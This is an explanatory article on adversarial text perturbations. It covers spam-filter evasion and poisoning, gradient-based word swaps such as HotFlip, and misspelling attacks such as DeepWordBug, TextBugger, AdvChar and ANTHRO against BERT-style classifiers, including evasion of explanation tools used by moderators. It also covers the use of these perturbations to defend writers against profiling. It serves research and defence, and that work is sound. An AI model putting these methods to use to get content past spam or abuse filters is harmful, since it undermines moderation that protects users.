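# Small Changes to Text That Mislead Classifiers but Not Readers, and Their Use in Privacy Attacks and Defences

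## Text classifiers, adversarial examples and privacy attacks

A text classifier is a computer program that assigns a piece of writing one label from a fixed list. Email services use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate mail, shops use them to sort reviews into favourable and unfavourable, and online platforms use them to find abusive posts. Many classifiers are accurate on ordinary text, but changing a few characters or replacing a word or two with synonyms can often make them give the wrong label, even though a human reader would label the text as before. Researchers call such a small change a perturbation and the altered text an adversarial example.

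Spammers exploit classifiers' weakness to small changes in text, which makes it a security problem. Such changes can also protect privacy, because they can mislead some classifiers that guess a writer's age, gender or location from ordinary posts.

### From a review to a label

Suppose a classifier must label the film review "The plot is thin but the acting is superb" as positive, neutral or negative. It first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words but sometimes pieces of words. A less common word such as "superb" might become "super" and "b". The classifier then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers (often several hundred) that represents the token in all later calculations. Tokens that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so attackers can use embeddings to look for synonyms, as Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) explain in *Token-Modification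 Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*. The rest of the model combines the embeddings, computes a score for each label and chooses the label with the highest score.

Older classifiers did this more crudely. *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* (Wittel and Wu, 2004) describes filters that reduce a message to a set of features, mostly words, and ignore their order. A Bayesian filter, the most popular kind at the time, estimates the probability that a message is spam from how often its words occurred in earlier spam and legitimate mail. Like a neural network classifier, it takes in text and outputs a score, but it computes the score differently.

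How close a text lies to the wrong label is a matter of subtraction. Write $x$ for the text, $y$ for its true label and $s_k(x)$ for the score of label $k$. The margin is the score of the true label minus the best score among the others:

$$f(x) = s_y(x) - \max_{k \neq y} s_k(x)$$

Suppose the classifier scores the review 2.1 for positive, 0.4 for neutral and 1.3 for negative (invented numbers). The margin is 0.8 and the label is correct. The reviewer then replaces "superb" with "first-rate", and the scores become 1.2, 0.5 and 1.5. The margin falls to −0.3 and the label changes to negative, though readers would still see the same opinion of the acting.

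An adversarial example therefore has to meet three conditions: the original text has a margin above zero, the perturbed text has a margin below zero, and a person would still give the perturbed text its original label. Anyone with the scores can check the first two by arithmetic. The third depends on readers' judgment, which attackers can only approximate with rules, such as a cap on the number of edits or a requirement that the meaning stay the same. Roth and colleagues use an example from machine translation to show how much the choice of rule matters. An attack changed "100°F" to "102°F" in an English sentence, and the German output then gave the temperature as 22°C. The attack counts as a success if the rule only forbids suspicious-looking text, but not if the rule requires the same meaning.

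Some attackers want one particular wrong label and others will take any. With only two labels, as in spam filtering, the distinction disappears.

### What the perturber knows

The target model is the classifier that a perturbation is meant to mislead. How hard it is to mislead depends on how much the perturber can find out about it. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, grades this knowledge as perfect, limited or zero; other authors call the corresponding attacks white-box, grey-box and black-box. For text, it helps to ask what the perturber can learn about the margin.

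With access to the model's internals, the perturber can calculate how the margin responds to each number in each embedding, and so which words to change first. With access to only the scores, the perturber can submit trial edits, compute the margin each time and keep the edits that lower it. With access to only the labels, the perturber learns just whether the margin is above or below zero, so an edit that brings the text most of the way to a flip looks the same as one that does nothing. *TextDecepter* (2020), which describes a label-only attack, claims to be the first of its kind against text classifiers. Label-only attacks are nonetheless practical. NIST, the US standards institute, reports in its taxonomy *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

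Sometimes the perturber cannot query the target model at all. The usual approach, described in the survey *Towards a Robust Deep Neural Network in Texts* (2019), is to train a surrogate model, find a perturbation that misleads it, and hope that the perturbation also misleads the target. How often it does so is called its transferability. Biggio and Roli object to calling this setting "zero knowledge", because an attacker always knows what task the classifier performs and can guess from that roughly what data it was trained on.

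Adversarial examples made against one model can also mislead another, a property called transferability, but the rate varies widely. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, measured it on images of handwritten digits. They trained two networks that differed only in size, with 100 and 200 units in each hidden layer, and altered a set of images for each network until it misclassified all of them. The images made against the smaller network misled the larger one 6.6% of the time, and the rate in the other direction was 20.3%. Stronger random noise misled neither network, so the perturbations worked because of something the two models shared. Across all the pairs of models in the experiment, the rate ranged from 2% to 87.1%.

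### Changing the input or changing the model

These methods change the target model's input but not the model itself. Security researchers call this evasion. In a poisoning attack, by contrast, the attacker corrupts the model by tampering with its training data.

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) tested a poisoning attack on a Bayesian spam filter that retrained itself on every message it classified. The filter received 3,417 genuine spams mixed with 341,700 extra spam messages, each with a single random eight-letter word as its body. Such a filter can rate a word by the share of known spam that contains it, so a flood of unique nonsense words lowers the rating of every real spam word. The filter's detection rate fell from 99.80% to under 97%. The attack let 101 spam messages through but needed more than 3,000 extra messages for each, and Graham-Cumming called it impractical.

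Much of the "poisoning" described in the spam literature, such as adding innocent words to a message to get it delivered, is now called evasion.

### Two privacy attacks

Attribute inference means predicting a writer's personal trait, such as age or location, from text that does not state it. The attacker, who may be an advertiser, a data broker or the social network itself, collects data from people who make the trait public, trains a classifier on it, and uses the classifier to guess the trait for everyone else. *Defending against Machine Learning based Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jia and Gong, 2019) describes this procedure for ratings, page likes and lists of friends, and gives Cambridge Analytica, the firm at the centre of Facebook's 2018 data scandal, as a real-world example. Posts and comments can be used instead of likes. NIST uses the same term for a different attack,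 in which the attacker recovers sensitive details about the records a model was trained on.

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a given text was in a model's training data. The answer can be damaging by itself. For example, if a clinic trained a model on letters from its patients, proving that a letter was in the training set would also prove that its writer was a patient. Attackers usually rely on the model's confidence scores, which tend to be higher for training texts than for new ones, and often they only need to be able to query the model. The attack threatens the people whose texts were used for training, even if they have never used the model.

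### A profiler is also a text classifier

Like a spam filter, a program that guesses a writer's gender from a blog post computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. It therefore also has a margin that the right edit can push below zero. In *AttriGuard*, Jia and Gong (2018) used evasion attacks to protect privacy, and they say they were the first to do so.

Who counts as the attacker depends on the application. In spam filtering, the mail provider runs the classifier and is the defender, while the spammer who perturbs the text is the attacker. In profiling, the party that runs the classifier is the attacker, here called the inference attacker, and the writer who perturbs the text is the defender. In membership inference, the inference attacker queries a model that belongs to somebody else, and the defenders are the model's owner and the people whose texts it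 was trained on. The attacker can use perturbations in this setting.

The writer's position is harder than the spammer's in at least one respect. A spammer can open an account with the mail provider and test messages on it, but a writer has no such account with a data broker and may not know that the broker exists. Jia and Gong therefore call transferability the key to the approach, because the defender has to train a surrogate profiler and rely on the perturbations also misleading the broker's profiler.

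There is a further trap. If a trait has two values and every protected writer's label flips, an attacker who knows about the defence only has to reverse the guess. AttriGuard avoids this by choosing at random. For each possible value $i$ of the trait, it finds the smallest change $r_i$ to the user's data that makes the surrogate predict that value. It then picks one of these changes with probability

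$$M_i = \frac{p_i}{\mu \lVert r_i \rVert_0 + \lambda}$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the time the defender would like the attacker to guess $i$, and $\lVert r_i \rVert_0$ counts the entries that the change alters. The constants $\mu$ and $\lambda$ keep the average number of alterations within a budget and make the probabilities add up to one. With equal values of $p_i$ and a generous budget, the attacker's guess is close to a coin toss or the roll of a die. When the budget is tight, the cheaper changes come up more often. The software does not need to know the user's true trait at all.

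Jia and Gong tested AttriGuard on people's ratings of apps in the Google Play store, using several classifiers that infer the city where each person lived. Altering at most four ratings per person, on average, cut the classifiers' accuracy by 75%. The defence also remained effective against classifiers hardened against adversarial examples, though Jia and Gong expect that better hardening would force users to make larger changes. These results are good evidence that small changes can protect people from this kind of inference, but weaker evidence that the method would work for text, because a word added to a sentence has to fit the words around it, whereas a user can easily add a rating for one more app.

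### From spam to neural networks

Spammers were altering text to get past filters before researchers had a theory of it. *The Spammer's Compendium*, which Graham-Cumming presented at a conference in January 2003, catalogued their tricks, including "M O R T G A G E" with spaces between the letters and "V1DE0 T4PE" with digits for vowels. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* gives "v.ia.g.ra" as another common example. People could read these easily, but simple word filters missed them. Paul Graham, a programmer and early champion of Bayesian filters, observes in *So Far, So Good* that a message can get past such a filter only by containing more good tokens or fewer bad ones. Misspelling a suspicious word removes a bad token, and padding the message with innocent words adds good ones.

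At the MIT Spam Conference in 2004, Graham-Cumming discussed padding spam with extra words to get it past a filter. When he used random words, only 0.04% of the padded messages got through. He then sent 10,000 padded messages to one user, each with a hidden remote image that revealed whether the message had been delivered, and trained a second Bayesian filter on the results. This gave him a short list of words that did get spam past the first filter. Blocking remote images was enough to stop the attack.

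That year Wittel and Wu padded a short spam message with common English words instead of random dictionary words. One filter, SpamBayes, had easily caught the unpadded message. With 100 common words added, it labelled 943 of 1,000 versions legitimate and the rest unsure. Another filter, CRM114, let none through. Graham-Cumming reports a criticism of the SpamBayes result, that the test messages had very little header information, which real filters rely on heavily. Other papers from 2004 and 2005 described such attacks mathematically. Biggio and Roli date the start of the research field to these papers and complain that later authors wrongly date it to the work on images.

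Work on images made the subject famous. At the end of 2013, Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" for altered images that looked unchanged to the eye but that a neural network mislabelled. They produced one for every image they tried, and got one network to label a series of assorted pictures "ostrich". A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a much faster way to make them.

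Attacks on neural networks that process text began in about 2016, the year of the earliest one in the survey by Roth and colleagues. Early attacks were laborious. *Deep Text Classification Can be Fooled* (2017) attacked a classifier with 14 topic labels. With full access to the model, the preliminary analysis took 116 hours on a desktop computer, and each adversarial example then took about 15 minutes to craft. Volunteers who received 20 texts, half of them perturbed, had difficulty identifying the altered ones.

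A test by Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) suggests that searching for edits that work against a particular model is worth the effort. In *Evasion Attacks*, they trained a small neural network to detect spam text messages with 98.75% accuracy, then applied a preset list of edits to a handful of spam messages. The edits included misspellings such as "netw0rk cust0mer" for "network customer", extra spaces and a polite closing phrase. No message changed from spam to legitimate, and the model detected one spam message it had originally missed after the misspellings were added. Hummel and colleagues had deliberately left out any search for edits that work against the model, so they chose their edits without feedback, as the senders of random padding had in 2004.

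## Why changing words differs from changing pixels

An attacker with access to the internals of an image classifier can work out a good perturbation in a single calculation. The same calculation fails on text because a word, unlike a pixel, cannot change by a tiny amount.

### Tiny changes to many pixels

The calculation is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. Take a greyscale image as a list of numbers, one for each pixel, running from 0 for black to 1 for white. The attacker wants to raise the classifier's loss, a number that is high when the true label gets a low score. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each pixel, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets brighter. The method brightens every pixel with a positive entry and darkens every pixel with a negative one, all by the same amount $\varepsilon$:

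$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $y$ its true label and $J$ the loss. Running the network once forwards and once backwards gives the whole gradient.

No pixel changes by more than $\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ limits the perturbation's max norm, which is the size of its largest single change. Other attacks limit the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, or the number of pixels that change.

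A linear classifier shows why such small changes are enough. Suppose it labels images of handwritten digits, each with 784 pixels, and its margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values. The weights have a mean absolute value of 0.02 (an invented figure), and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. If the attacker moves every pixel in the direction that lowers the margin, the total effect is

$$784 \times 0.02 \times 0.1 \approx 1.57$$

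A shift of 1.57 is almost twice what would be needed to flip the label of the film review in the earlier example, which had a margin of 0.8. Yet no pixel has moved by more than a tenth of the range from black to white, which is too little to change how anyone reads the digit. Random noise of the same strength would cause a far smaller shift, because most of its effects cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.02, the typical shift would be about 0.06.

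The effect also grows with the number of pixels, while the cap on each pixel stays the same. A colour photograph 224 pixels square contains 150,528 numbers. With the same average weight, an $\varepsilon$ of 0.007 could shift the margin by about 21. That $\varepsilon$ is roughly the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, and Goodfellow and colleagues used it to make a well-known network mislabel a photograph.

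They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. Later evidence counts against this explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined networks made of many linear pieces and found that an image and its adversarial version lie on different pieces. The networks also switched pieces more often in the direction of the attack than in a random direction. The method still works well, even if the explanation is wrong.

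### No word is a tiny step from another

Pixels and words both take only certain values, but neighbouring pixel values, of which there are usually 256, look almost the same, while words have no such neighbours. The simplest way to turn a word into numbers is a one-hot vector, a list as long as the vocabulary with a 1 in that word's position and 0 everywhere else. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) point out in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification* that such a vector allows no infinitesimal change. If an attacker adds 0.007 to some of its entries, the result no longer represents any word.

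Norms are little help here because replacing one word with another always changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Swapping "good" for "great" is therefore as large a change as swapping "good" for "bad", whichever norm the attacker uses.

An attacker could apply the fast gradient sign method to the embeddings of a review, since their entries can take any value, but would then have to turn the result back into text. A shifted embedding typically matches no word in the dictionary, as *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes. Rounding to the nearest word gives back the original word if the shift was small, and may give a word that makes no sense in the sentence if the shift was large.

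Miyato and colleagues trained a film-review classifier to give steady answers when its embeddings shifted slightly, and a version of this training cut its error rate from 7.39% to 5.91%. They did not present the training as a defence, because an attacker who can only submit text cannot produce the shifted embeddings.

Image attacks depend on viewers missing small changes to many pixels, but Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) observe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* that changes to words are always perceptible. Even when a hurried reader misses a misspelling, a spell-checker can still find it from the character codes.

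Changing a single word can also reverse the meaning of a text, whereas slightly brightening one pixel never does this to a photograph. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of "this was a good movie", where changing "good" to "bad" ought to change the label. A classifier that then switches from positive to negative is correct, because the attacker has written a different review.

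### Noticed but read the same way

Most attacks on text therefore make changes that a reader may notice, provided that the text still seems to deserve its original label. In one of Ebrahimi and colleagues' examples, a news report about the South African township of Soweto ends with the phrase "a mood of optimism". Changing "mood" to "mooP" moved the classifier from 57% confidence in "World" to 95% confidence in "Sci/Tech". A reader can see the odd capital letter but would not take the report for science news. Alzantot and colleagues changed a few words in a negative film review, including "terrible acting" to "horrific acting", and their classifier then labelled the review positive.

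Image researchers sometimes accept this weaker standard too. Goodfellow and colleagues used an $\varepsilon$ of 0.25 on handwritten digits, a quarter of the brightness range, and made a simple classifier wrong 99.9% of the time. They justified this large value by arguing that people could still read the digits easily. With images, unlike text, an attacker can often meet the stricter standard as well.

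The word "imperceptible" can therefore mislead when applied to attacks on text. In *Imperceptible Black-box Adversarial Perturbations*, Brucker uses it for a method that replaces words with synonyms. The substitutions may read naturally, but anyone who compared the original and altered texts would see them.

Preserving a text's meaning is not always the same as preserving its correct label. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, imagine a classifier that separates Modern from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" preserves the meaning but may well change the correct label. If a program instead guesses the writer's age, no edit can change the correct label, so the writer needs to preserve the meaning only for the sake of readers.

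### Estimating the effect of a swap

Although a word cannot change gradually, the gradient is still useful for choosing a replacement. Alzantot and colleagues say that computing a gradient with respect to the input words is impossible. Ebrahimi and colleagues' method, HotFlip, gets round this by treating the entries of a one-hot vector as ordinary numbers. A network multiplies the vector by a table of embeddings to produce an embedding, and this multiplication also works with fractions. The loss therefore has a gradient with respect to every entry, even though only vectors with a single 1 represent real text.

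Suppose an attacker wants to replace symbol $a$ at position $i$ with symbol $b$. A symbol may be a character, a word or a token. The entry for $a$ falls by 1 and the entry for $b$ rises by 1. Multiplying each change by its gradient and adding the results gives an estimate of the change in the loss:

$$\Delta J \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_i^{(a)}}$$

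The attacker chooses the position and replacement with the largest estimate. Testing every single-character replacement in a text of 200 characters, with an alphabet of 70, would require running the classifier 13,800 times. HotFlip estimates the effects of all these replacements from one forward and one backward pass. It treats an inserted or deleted character as a series of replacements, since the later characters in the word all shift by one place.

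The same estimate can be written with embeddings. If $e_a$ and $e_b$ are the embeddings of the two symbols and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at that position, then

$$\Delta J \approx (e_b - e_a) \cdot g$$

As an invented example, suppose "superb" has the embedding (1.0, 0.4), "first-rate" has (0.6, 0.9), and the gradient is (−0.5, 0.8). Replacing "superb" with "first-rate" changes the embedding by (−0.4, 0.5), so the estimated rise in the loss is 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6. If "excellent" has the embedding (1.1, 0.3), its estimate is −0.13, so the attacker would not try it first.

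The formula is still used, and not only to attack classifiers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) applies it to a language model's written reasoning. The aim is to replace tokens so that a copycat model trained on the reasoning performs worse.

### When the estimate misleads

A gradient gives the slope of the loss at the original text, but a replacement moves all the way to another symbol. Suppose that moving gradually from "superb" to "first-rate" changed the loss by $0.6t - 0.9t^2$, where $t$ runs from 0 at the first word to 1 at the second. The slope at the start is 0.6, so HotFlip would predict a rise of 0.6. The loss actually falls by 0.3, so the swap helps the classifier.

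For a step of 0.01, the predicted change is 0.006 and the actual change is 0.00591. An image attacker can take a step that small and rely on the slope, but a text attacker has to go all the way to $t = 1$ because no text exists in between. Roth and colleagues add that the estimate assumes the rest of the text stays fixed, so the estimates for two swaps may not hold when an attacker makes both. HotFlip deals with this by recomputing the gradient after each change.

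Several researchers have measured how accurate the estimate is. Su, Nakov and Cardie (2024), in *Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent*, attacked search systems that rank passages by their embeddings. The estimate ranked the best replacement first only 9% of the time, but in the top ten 58% of the time. Both rates are far better than guessing, since there are tens of thousands of tokens to choose from.

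In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) got a less favourable result on a different task, which was to find text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a language model. They sampled replacements from the 1,024 with the best estimates. Replacements near the top of this ranking improved the result hardly more often than those near the bottom, though the biggest improvements came disproportionately from the top. The estimate also missed many good replacements, and the tokens it rated worst were mostly punctuation and formatting.

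Attackers can therefore use the gradient to shortlist candidates and then run the model on each one. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared this procedure with random substitution on six small language models (four versions of GPT-2 and two of Qwen2.5). They picked random positions in 300 passages from Wikipedia articles. At each position, they tested the 50 tokens with the highest gradient estimates and kept the best one if it raised the model's loss. For comparison, they put random tokens in the same positions.

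The gradient-guided substitutions raised the loss more than random ones in all six models. In the smallest GPT-2, the loss on unaltered text was 3.92. Replacing up to 5% of tokens raised it to 5.38 with guided substitutions and 4.81 with random ones. Replacing up to 30% raised it to 11.03 and 8.52, respectively. Across the six models, the gap in loss between the two ranged from 0.53 to 0.65 at the lower rate and from 1.19 to 2.51 at the higher rate.

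Much of this advantage seems to come from testing the candidates. When Chan and colleagues tried only the token with the highest estimate, the loss in the smallest GPT-2 at the 30% rate was 8.91, not far above the 8.52 for random tokens. The comparison is rough, because the shorter list probably led to fewer accepted changes.

The experiment is also weak evidence of how often a classifier would change its label, because the loss measures how badly a language model predicts the next token, and the substitutes did not have to preserve the meaning. When Chan and colleagues instead measured how much the models' own continuations changed, the gap was smaller, at 0.64 against 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1.

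### Why attackers have to search

Suppose an attacker has a 20-word sentence and eight acceptable substitutes for each word. Each position then has nine options, including the original word, so the number of possible texts is

$$9^{20} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{19}$$

At a million texts a second, testing every combination of synonyms would take about 385,000 years. Allowing at most four changes cuts the number of combinations to about 20 million, which is still a lot of queries for one sentence. Without a list of synonyms to narrow the choice, Su and colleagues calculate that a vocabulary of 32,500 tokens allows about $10^{135}$ passages of 30 tokens.

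The number of possible changes does not by itself explain why changing words is hard. If each pixel in an image of a digit could only stay the same, move up one step or move down one step, there would be about $10^{374}$ possible images, but the fast gradient sign method picks one without searching through the others. It can do this because the slope predicts the effect of a tiny step well, and the effects of many tiny steps roughly add up.

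Text is harder to attack than images because one word swap can strengthen, cancel or reverse the effect of another. If the effects added up, the attacker could test the 160 single swaps in the 20-word sentence and combine the best one at each position. Because they don't, attackers use search algorithms that test promising combinations and skip the rest.

### What replaces the pixel cap

A single number caps how much an attacker can change an image's pixels. This cap is easy to check, and if it is small enough, people will see no difference. Attackers who change text have to combine several cruder limits.

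The easiest limit to apply is a cap on the number of edits. It works fairly well for misspellings, since readers can usually recover a word after one or two wrong letters, but it ignores how edits affect meaning. Morris and colleagues illustrate this using Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" takes only one edit but changes the line's meaning. A version with "conpp$haaare" and "5umm3r's" takes many character edits, though a patient reader can still work out the original.

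Attackers can also limit the distance between the embeddings of the old and new words, but opposites often appear in the same contexts, so their embeddings can be close too. Miyato and colleagues found "bad" among the ten nearest neighbours of "good" in their ordinary classifier. Attackers can reduce this problem by adjusting the embeddings to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. Roth and colleagues point out that a word with several senses still has only one embedding, so the substitute may fit the wrong sense.

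An attacker can take account of context by comparing whole sentences. A separate model turns the original and edited sentences into lists of numbers, and the attacker rejects the edit if the two lists are not similar enough. The similarity score can be high even when the edits make little sense. Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PerturbScore*, replaced five words at random in a news item about Apple recalling batteries, turning "Apple" into "Overcast" and "voluntarily" into "trenton". The score was still 0.880 on a scale where 1 means identical. An attack that looks for synonyms also changed five words and scored almost the same, 0.889, but only its edits changed the classifier's label.

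Grammar checkers catch errors such as "Shall I compares thee", but they miss changes of meaning, such as replacing "a summer's day" with "a winter's day". They can pass sentences that no one would write. Morris and colleagues found that an attack had changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction". Grammar rules can also be too strict, because a sentence with a mistake may keep its meaning. The setting matters too, since an odd phrase that passes in a child's homework may arouse suspicion in an academic paper.

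Adding more limits makes the surviving examples more convincing but much rarer. Ebrahimi and colleagues let their character-level attack alter up to 10% of the characters in a news item. It misled the classifier more than 90% of the time, even counting only wrong labels given with at least 90% confidence. Their word-level attack on film reviews could replace a word only with one that had a similar embedding and the same part of speech, and could not change common function words. With one or two substitutions, they found only 41 adversarial examples, 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. The two tests used different classifiers and datasets, so the figures are not directly comparable.

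### Where text behaves more like images

The contrast with images is weaker for some edits. Invisible characters, for example, change the character codes but not what appears on the screen. Classifiers that read text character by character are also somewhat like image classifiers, because they compute an embedding for any string of letters, including misspellings, whereas a classifier that looks up whole words may treat every unfamiliar word alike. Ebrahimi and colleagues suggest that this puts the embeddings closer together, so that a small edit can move a word next to an unrelated one. In their classifier, the nearest neighbours of "llps", a misspelling of "Alps", included "lips" and "laps".

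The difference almost disappears for an attacker who can feed embeddings straight into a model, such as someone running it on their own computer. The attacker then does not need to find matching words, and can take small steps and cap their norm as with pixels. A writer who posts on a website cannot do this, because the site accepts only characters.

Li and colleagues use embeddings to measure the size of word edits. For each edited text, they look for the smallest shift in the original text's embeddings that changes the classifier's output by the same amount as the edit does. The resulting scale is continuous, but it measures an edit's effect on the classifier, not on a reader.

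A model that resists small shifts in embeddings may still be fooled by word swaps. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) studied models that rank search results or rate chatbots' answers. They trained some models on embedding shifts with a capped norm and others on token swaps chosen by HotFlip, then tested them against several kinds of attack. Training against one kind of attack did not reliably protect a model against the others.

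## Character changes: misspellings, look-alike letters and invisible characters

The simplest way to hide a word from a classifier is to misspell it. Suppose an email filter treats "funding" as a single token and has learned that it often appears in phishing messages. If the sender writes "fudning" instead, the filter has no token for the whole word and may split it into "fu", "dn" and "ing". The filter has an embedding for each fragment, but the fragments rarely appeared in this order in its training data, so it has not learned to connect them with phishing. A reader can still recognise the word from its shape and the rest of the sentence.

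Classifiers that look up whole words lose even more, because they give every unfamiliar word the same "unknown" embedding.

Other edits have the same effect, some of them without a visible mistake. The splits in this table are illustrative, since each model has its own vocabulary:

| Edit | What a reader sees | Tokens the classifier may receive |
|---|---|---|
| None | funding | "funding" |
| Two letters swapped | fudning | "fu", "dn", "ing" |
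| One letter deleted | fundng | "fund", "ng" |
| Accents added | fündïng | "f", "ü", "nd", "ï", "ng" |
| Cyrillic letter in place of "i" | funding | "fund", unknown, "ng" |
| Invisible character inserted | funding | "fun", unknown, "ding" |

A character change usually removes evidence for the correct label without adding any for the wrong one. The classifier's prediction changes only if the rest of the text favours another label, so the attacker's choice of which words to edit matters a great deal.

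### Finding the words to misspell

Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, introduced an attack called DeepWordBug that needs only the classifier's scores. It first measures how much each word matters. One of its methods replaces the word at position $i$ with the "unknown" token and records how far the score of the true label falls:

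$$R_i = s_y(x_1, \ldots, x_i, \ldots, x_n) - s_y(x_1, \ldots, \text{unknown}, \ldots, x_n)$$

The film review from earlier, "The plot is thin but the acting is superb", scored 2.1 for positive. Suppose the score falls to 0.9 without "superb" and rises to 2.6 without "thin" (invented numbers). Then $R_i$ is 1.2 for "superb" and −0.5 for "thin", so the attack misspells "superb" first. Misspelling "thin" would make the review look more positive. Scoring a text this way takes about one query per word.

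DeepWordBug then edits the highest-ranked words in one of four ways. It can turn "Artist" into "Artsit" by swapping two letters, "Arxist" by substituting one, "Artst" by deleting one or "Articst" by inserting one. Gao and colleagues argue that these edits will rarely produce another real word, because there are about eight billion possible strings of seven letters and a typical dictionary has at most 50,000 words. The argument is weaker for short words, since changing one letter can turn "heart" into "heard".

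The tests covered eight datasets, including news items, product reviews and spam, and allowed up to 30 character edits per text. A network that looked up whole words lost 68% of its original accuracy on average, compared with 7% when the attack chose words at random. The best way to choose words for this network was to compare its score for the text starting at each word with its score for the text starting just after that word. The type of edit made little difference, because the network gave almost any misspelled word the same "unknown" embedding.

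Choosing words by the size of the gradient worked much worse, even though it requires access to the model's internals. As with word swaps, replacing a word's embedding with the "unknown" embedding is probably too large a change for the gradient to predict its effect well.

A limit of 30 edits is high for short texts. The news items averaged 41 words, and each edit went to a different word, so the attack could misspell nearly three-quarters of an item. In spam emails, which averaged 190 words, it could misspell 16%. DeepWordBug also keeps editing until it reaches the limit, even if the label has already changed. The experiment is therefore better evidence that it matters which words are misspelled than that a few typos are enough to change the label.

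The misspellings also worked against networks other than the one they were made for. The accuracy of these other networks fell from around 90% to between 20% and 50%, even when they used different embeddings from the original network.

TextBugger, another attack from 2018, can make more kinds of edits. The survey *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Social Network Text Processing Applications* (2021) lists five: inserting a space into a word, deleting a character, swapping two characters, replacing a character with one that looks similar, and replacing the whole word with one of similar meaning. Spammers also inserted spaces when they wrote "M O R T G A G E".

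### Misleading the explanation as well

Some organisations pair a classifier with an explanation tool that highlights the words that most influenced each label. A moderator who sees odd words highlighted may suspect an attack. *Attacking interpretable NLP systems* (Abdukhamidov, Abuhmed and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvChar, an attack designed to change the label while leaving the highlighting largely unchanged.

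AdvChar uses the explanation tool's highlighting to score the importance of each word. Starting with the most important word, it replaces a character with a similar-looking one that is unfamiliar to the model. It then checks whether the label has changed and whether the words' order of importance is roughly the same. If the label has not changed, AdvChar keeps the edit and moves on to the next word. It abandons the attempt if the order shifts too far.

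Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested AdvChar on seven classifiers, three explanation tools and three datasets. Its success rate ranged from 45% to 81%, and the average number of characters it changed ranged from about 1.6 to 4.2. TextBugger changed far more characters, between 7 and 15 even on short film reviews, but was sometimes more successful. Against a film-review classifier built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, TextBugger succeeded 79% of the time, while AdvChar succeeded between 71% and 79% of the time, depending on the explanation tool.

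CANINE, one of the seven classifiers, reads characters directly and has no tokeniser, but AdvChar succeeded against it between 50% and 81% of the time. DeepWordBug also cut the accuracy of a character-reading network by an average of 49%. Broken tokens therefore explain only part of these attacks' success. A model that reads characters must learn to recognise words from their spelling, and it may learn little about spellings that are rare in its training data.

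AdvChar requires the attacker to see the explanations, which a service could prevent by showing them only to its own staff.

### Misspellings that people already use

Random typos can look machine-made. In *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022), Le, Lee and colleagues instead collected misspellings that people had written. Their attack, ANTHRO, draws on more than 600,000 of them, from about 18 million comments, tweets, search queries and other texts.

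ANTHRO finds misspellings of a word by searching for words that sound like it. It builds on Soundex, an old system for indexing surnames, which keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and turns the other consonants into digits. "Smith" and "Smyth" both become S530. Le and colleagues extended the system to treat "1" as "l" and "@" as "a", and to keep more of the opening letters so that fewer unrelated words share a code. They also limited how many letters could differ from the original. For example, a search for "democrats" finds "demokRATs", and a search for "dirty" finds "dirrrty".

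To check whether people really use such spellings, researchers generated versions of five offensive words with ANTHRO, TextBugger and DeepWordBug. Of ANTHRO's versions, 82% had each been used by at least 50 Reddit commenters, compared with 52% of TextBugger's and none of DeepWordBug's.

The attack itself resembles DeepWordBug. It ranks the words by importance, tries the collected misspellings of each and keeps the one that most lowers the score of the correct label. Le and colleagues compared it with three earlier attacks on classifiers that detect toxic comments, hate speech and cyberbullying. The classifiers were based on BERT and on RoBERTa, a similar model from Facebook. One of the earlier attacks, VIPER (2019), replaces letters with accented versions. DeepWordBug apparently used look-alike letters in this test instead of its original four edits. These are the average attack success rates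 over the three tasks:

| Attack | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 58% | 44% |
| VIPER | 7% | nearly 100% |
| TextBugger | 83% | 79% |
| ANTHRO | 75% | 85% |
| ANTHRO and TextBugger combined | 89% | 92% |

VIPER's success can depend heavily on how a model prepares its input. The version of BERT in this test removes accents before splitting the text into tokens, which undoes VIPER's edits. RoBERTa keeps the accents. When Le and colleagues removed them before passing the text to RoBERTa, VIPER's success rate fell to between 5% and 17%. ANTHRO also did better on RoBERTa than on BERT, because this version of BERT ignores capital letters. It processes "democRATs" as the ordinary word "democrats", whereas RoBERTa does not.

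The paper's abstract gives ANTHRO's success rates as about 83% on BERT and 91% on RoBERTa, but those figures are for ANTHRO combined with TextBugger. The combination achieved them even after programs had removed accents, replaced look-alike letters and tried to correct the spelling.

### Look-alike letters and hidden codes

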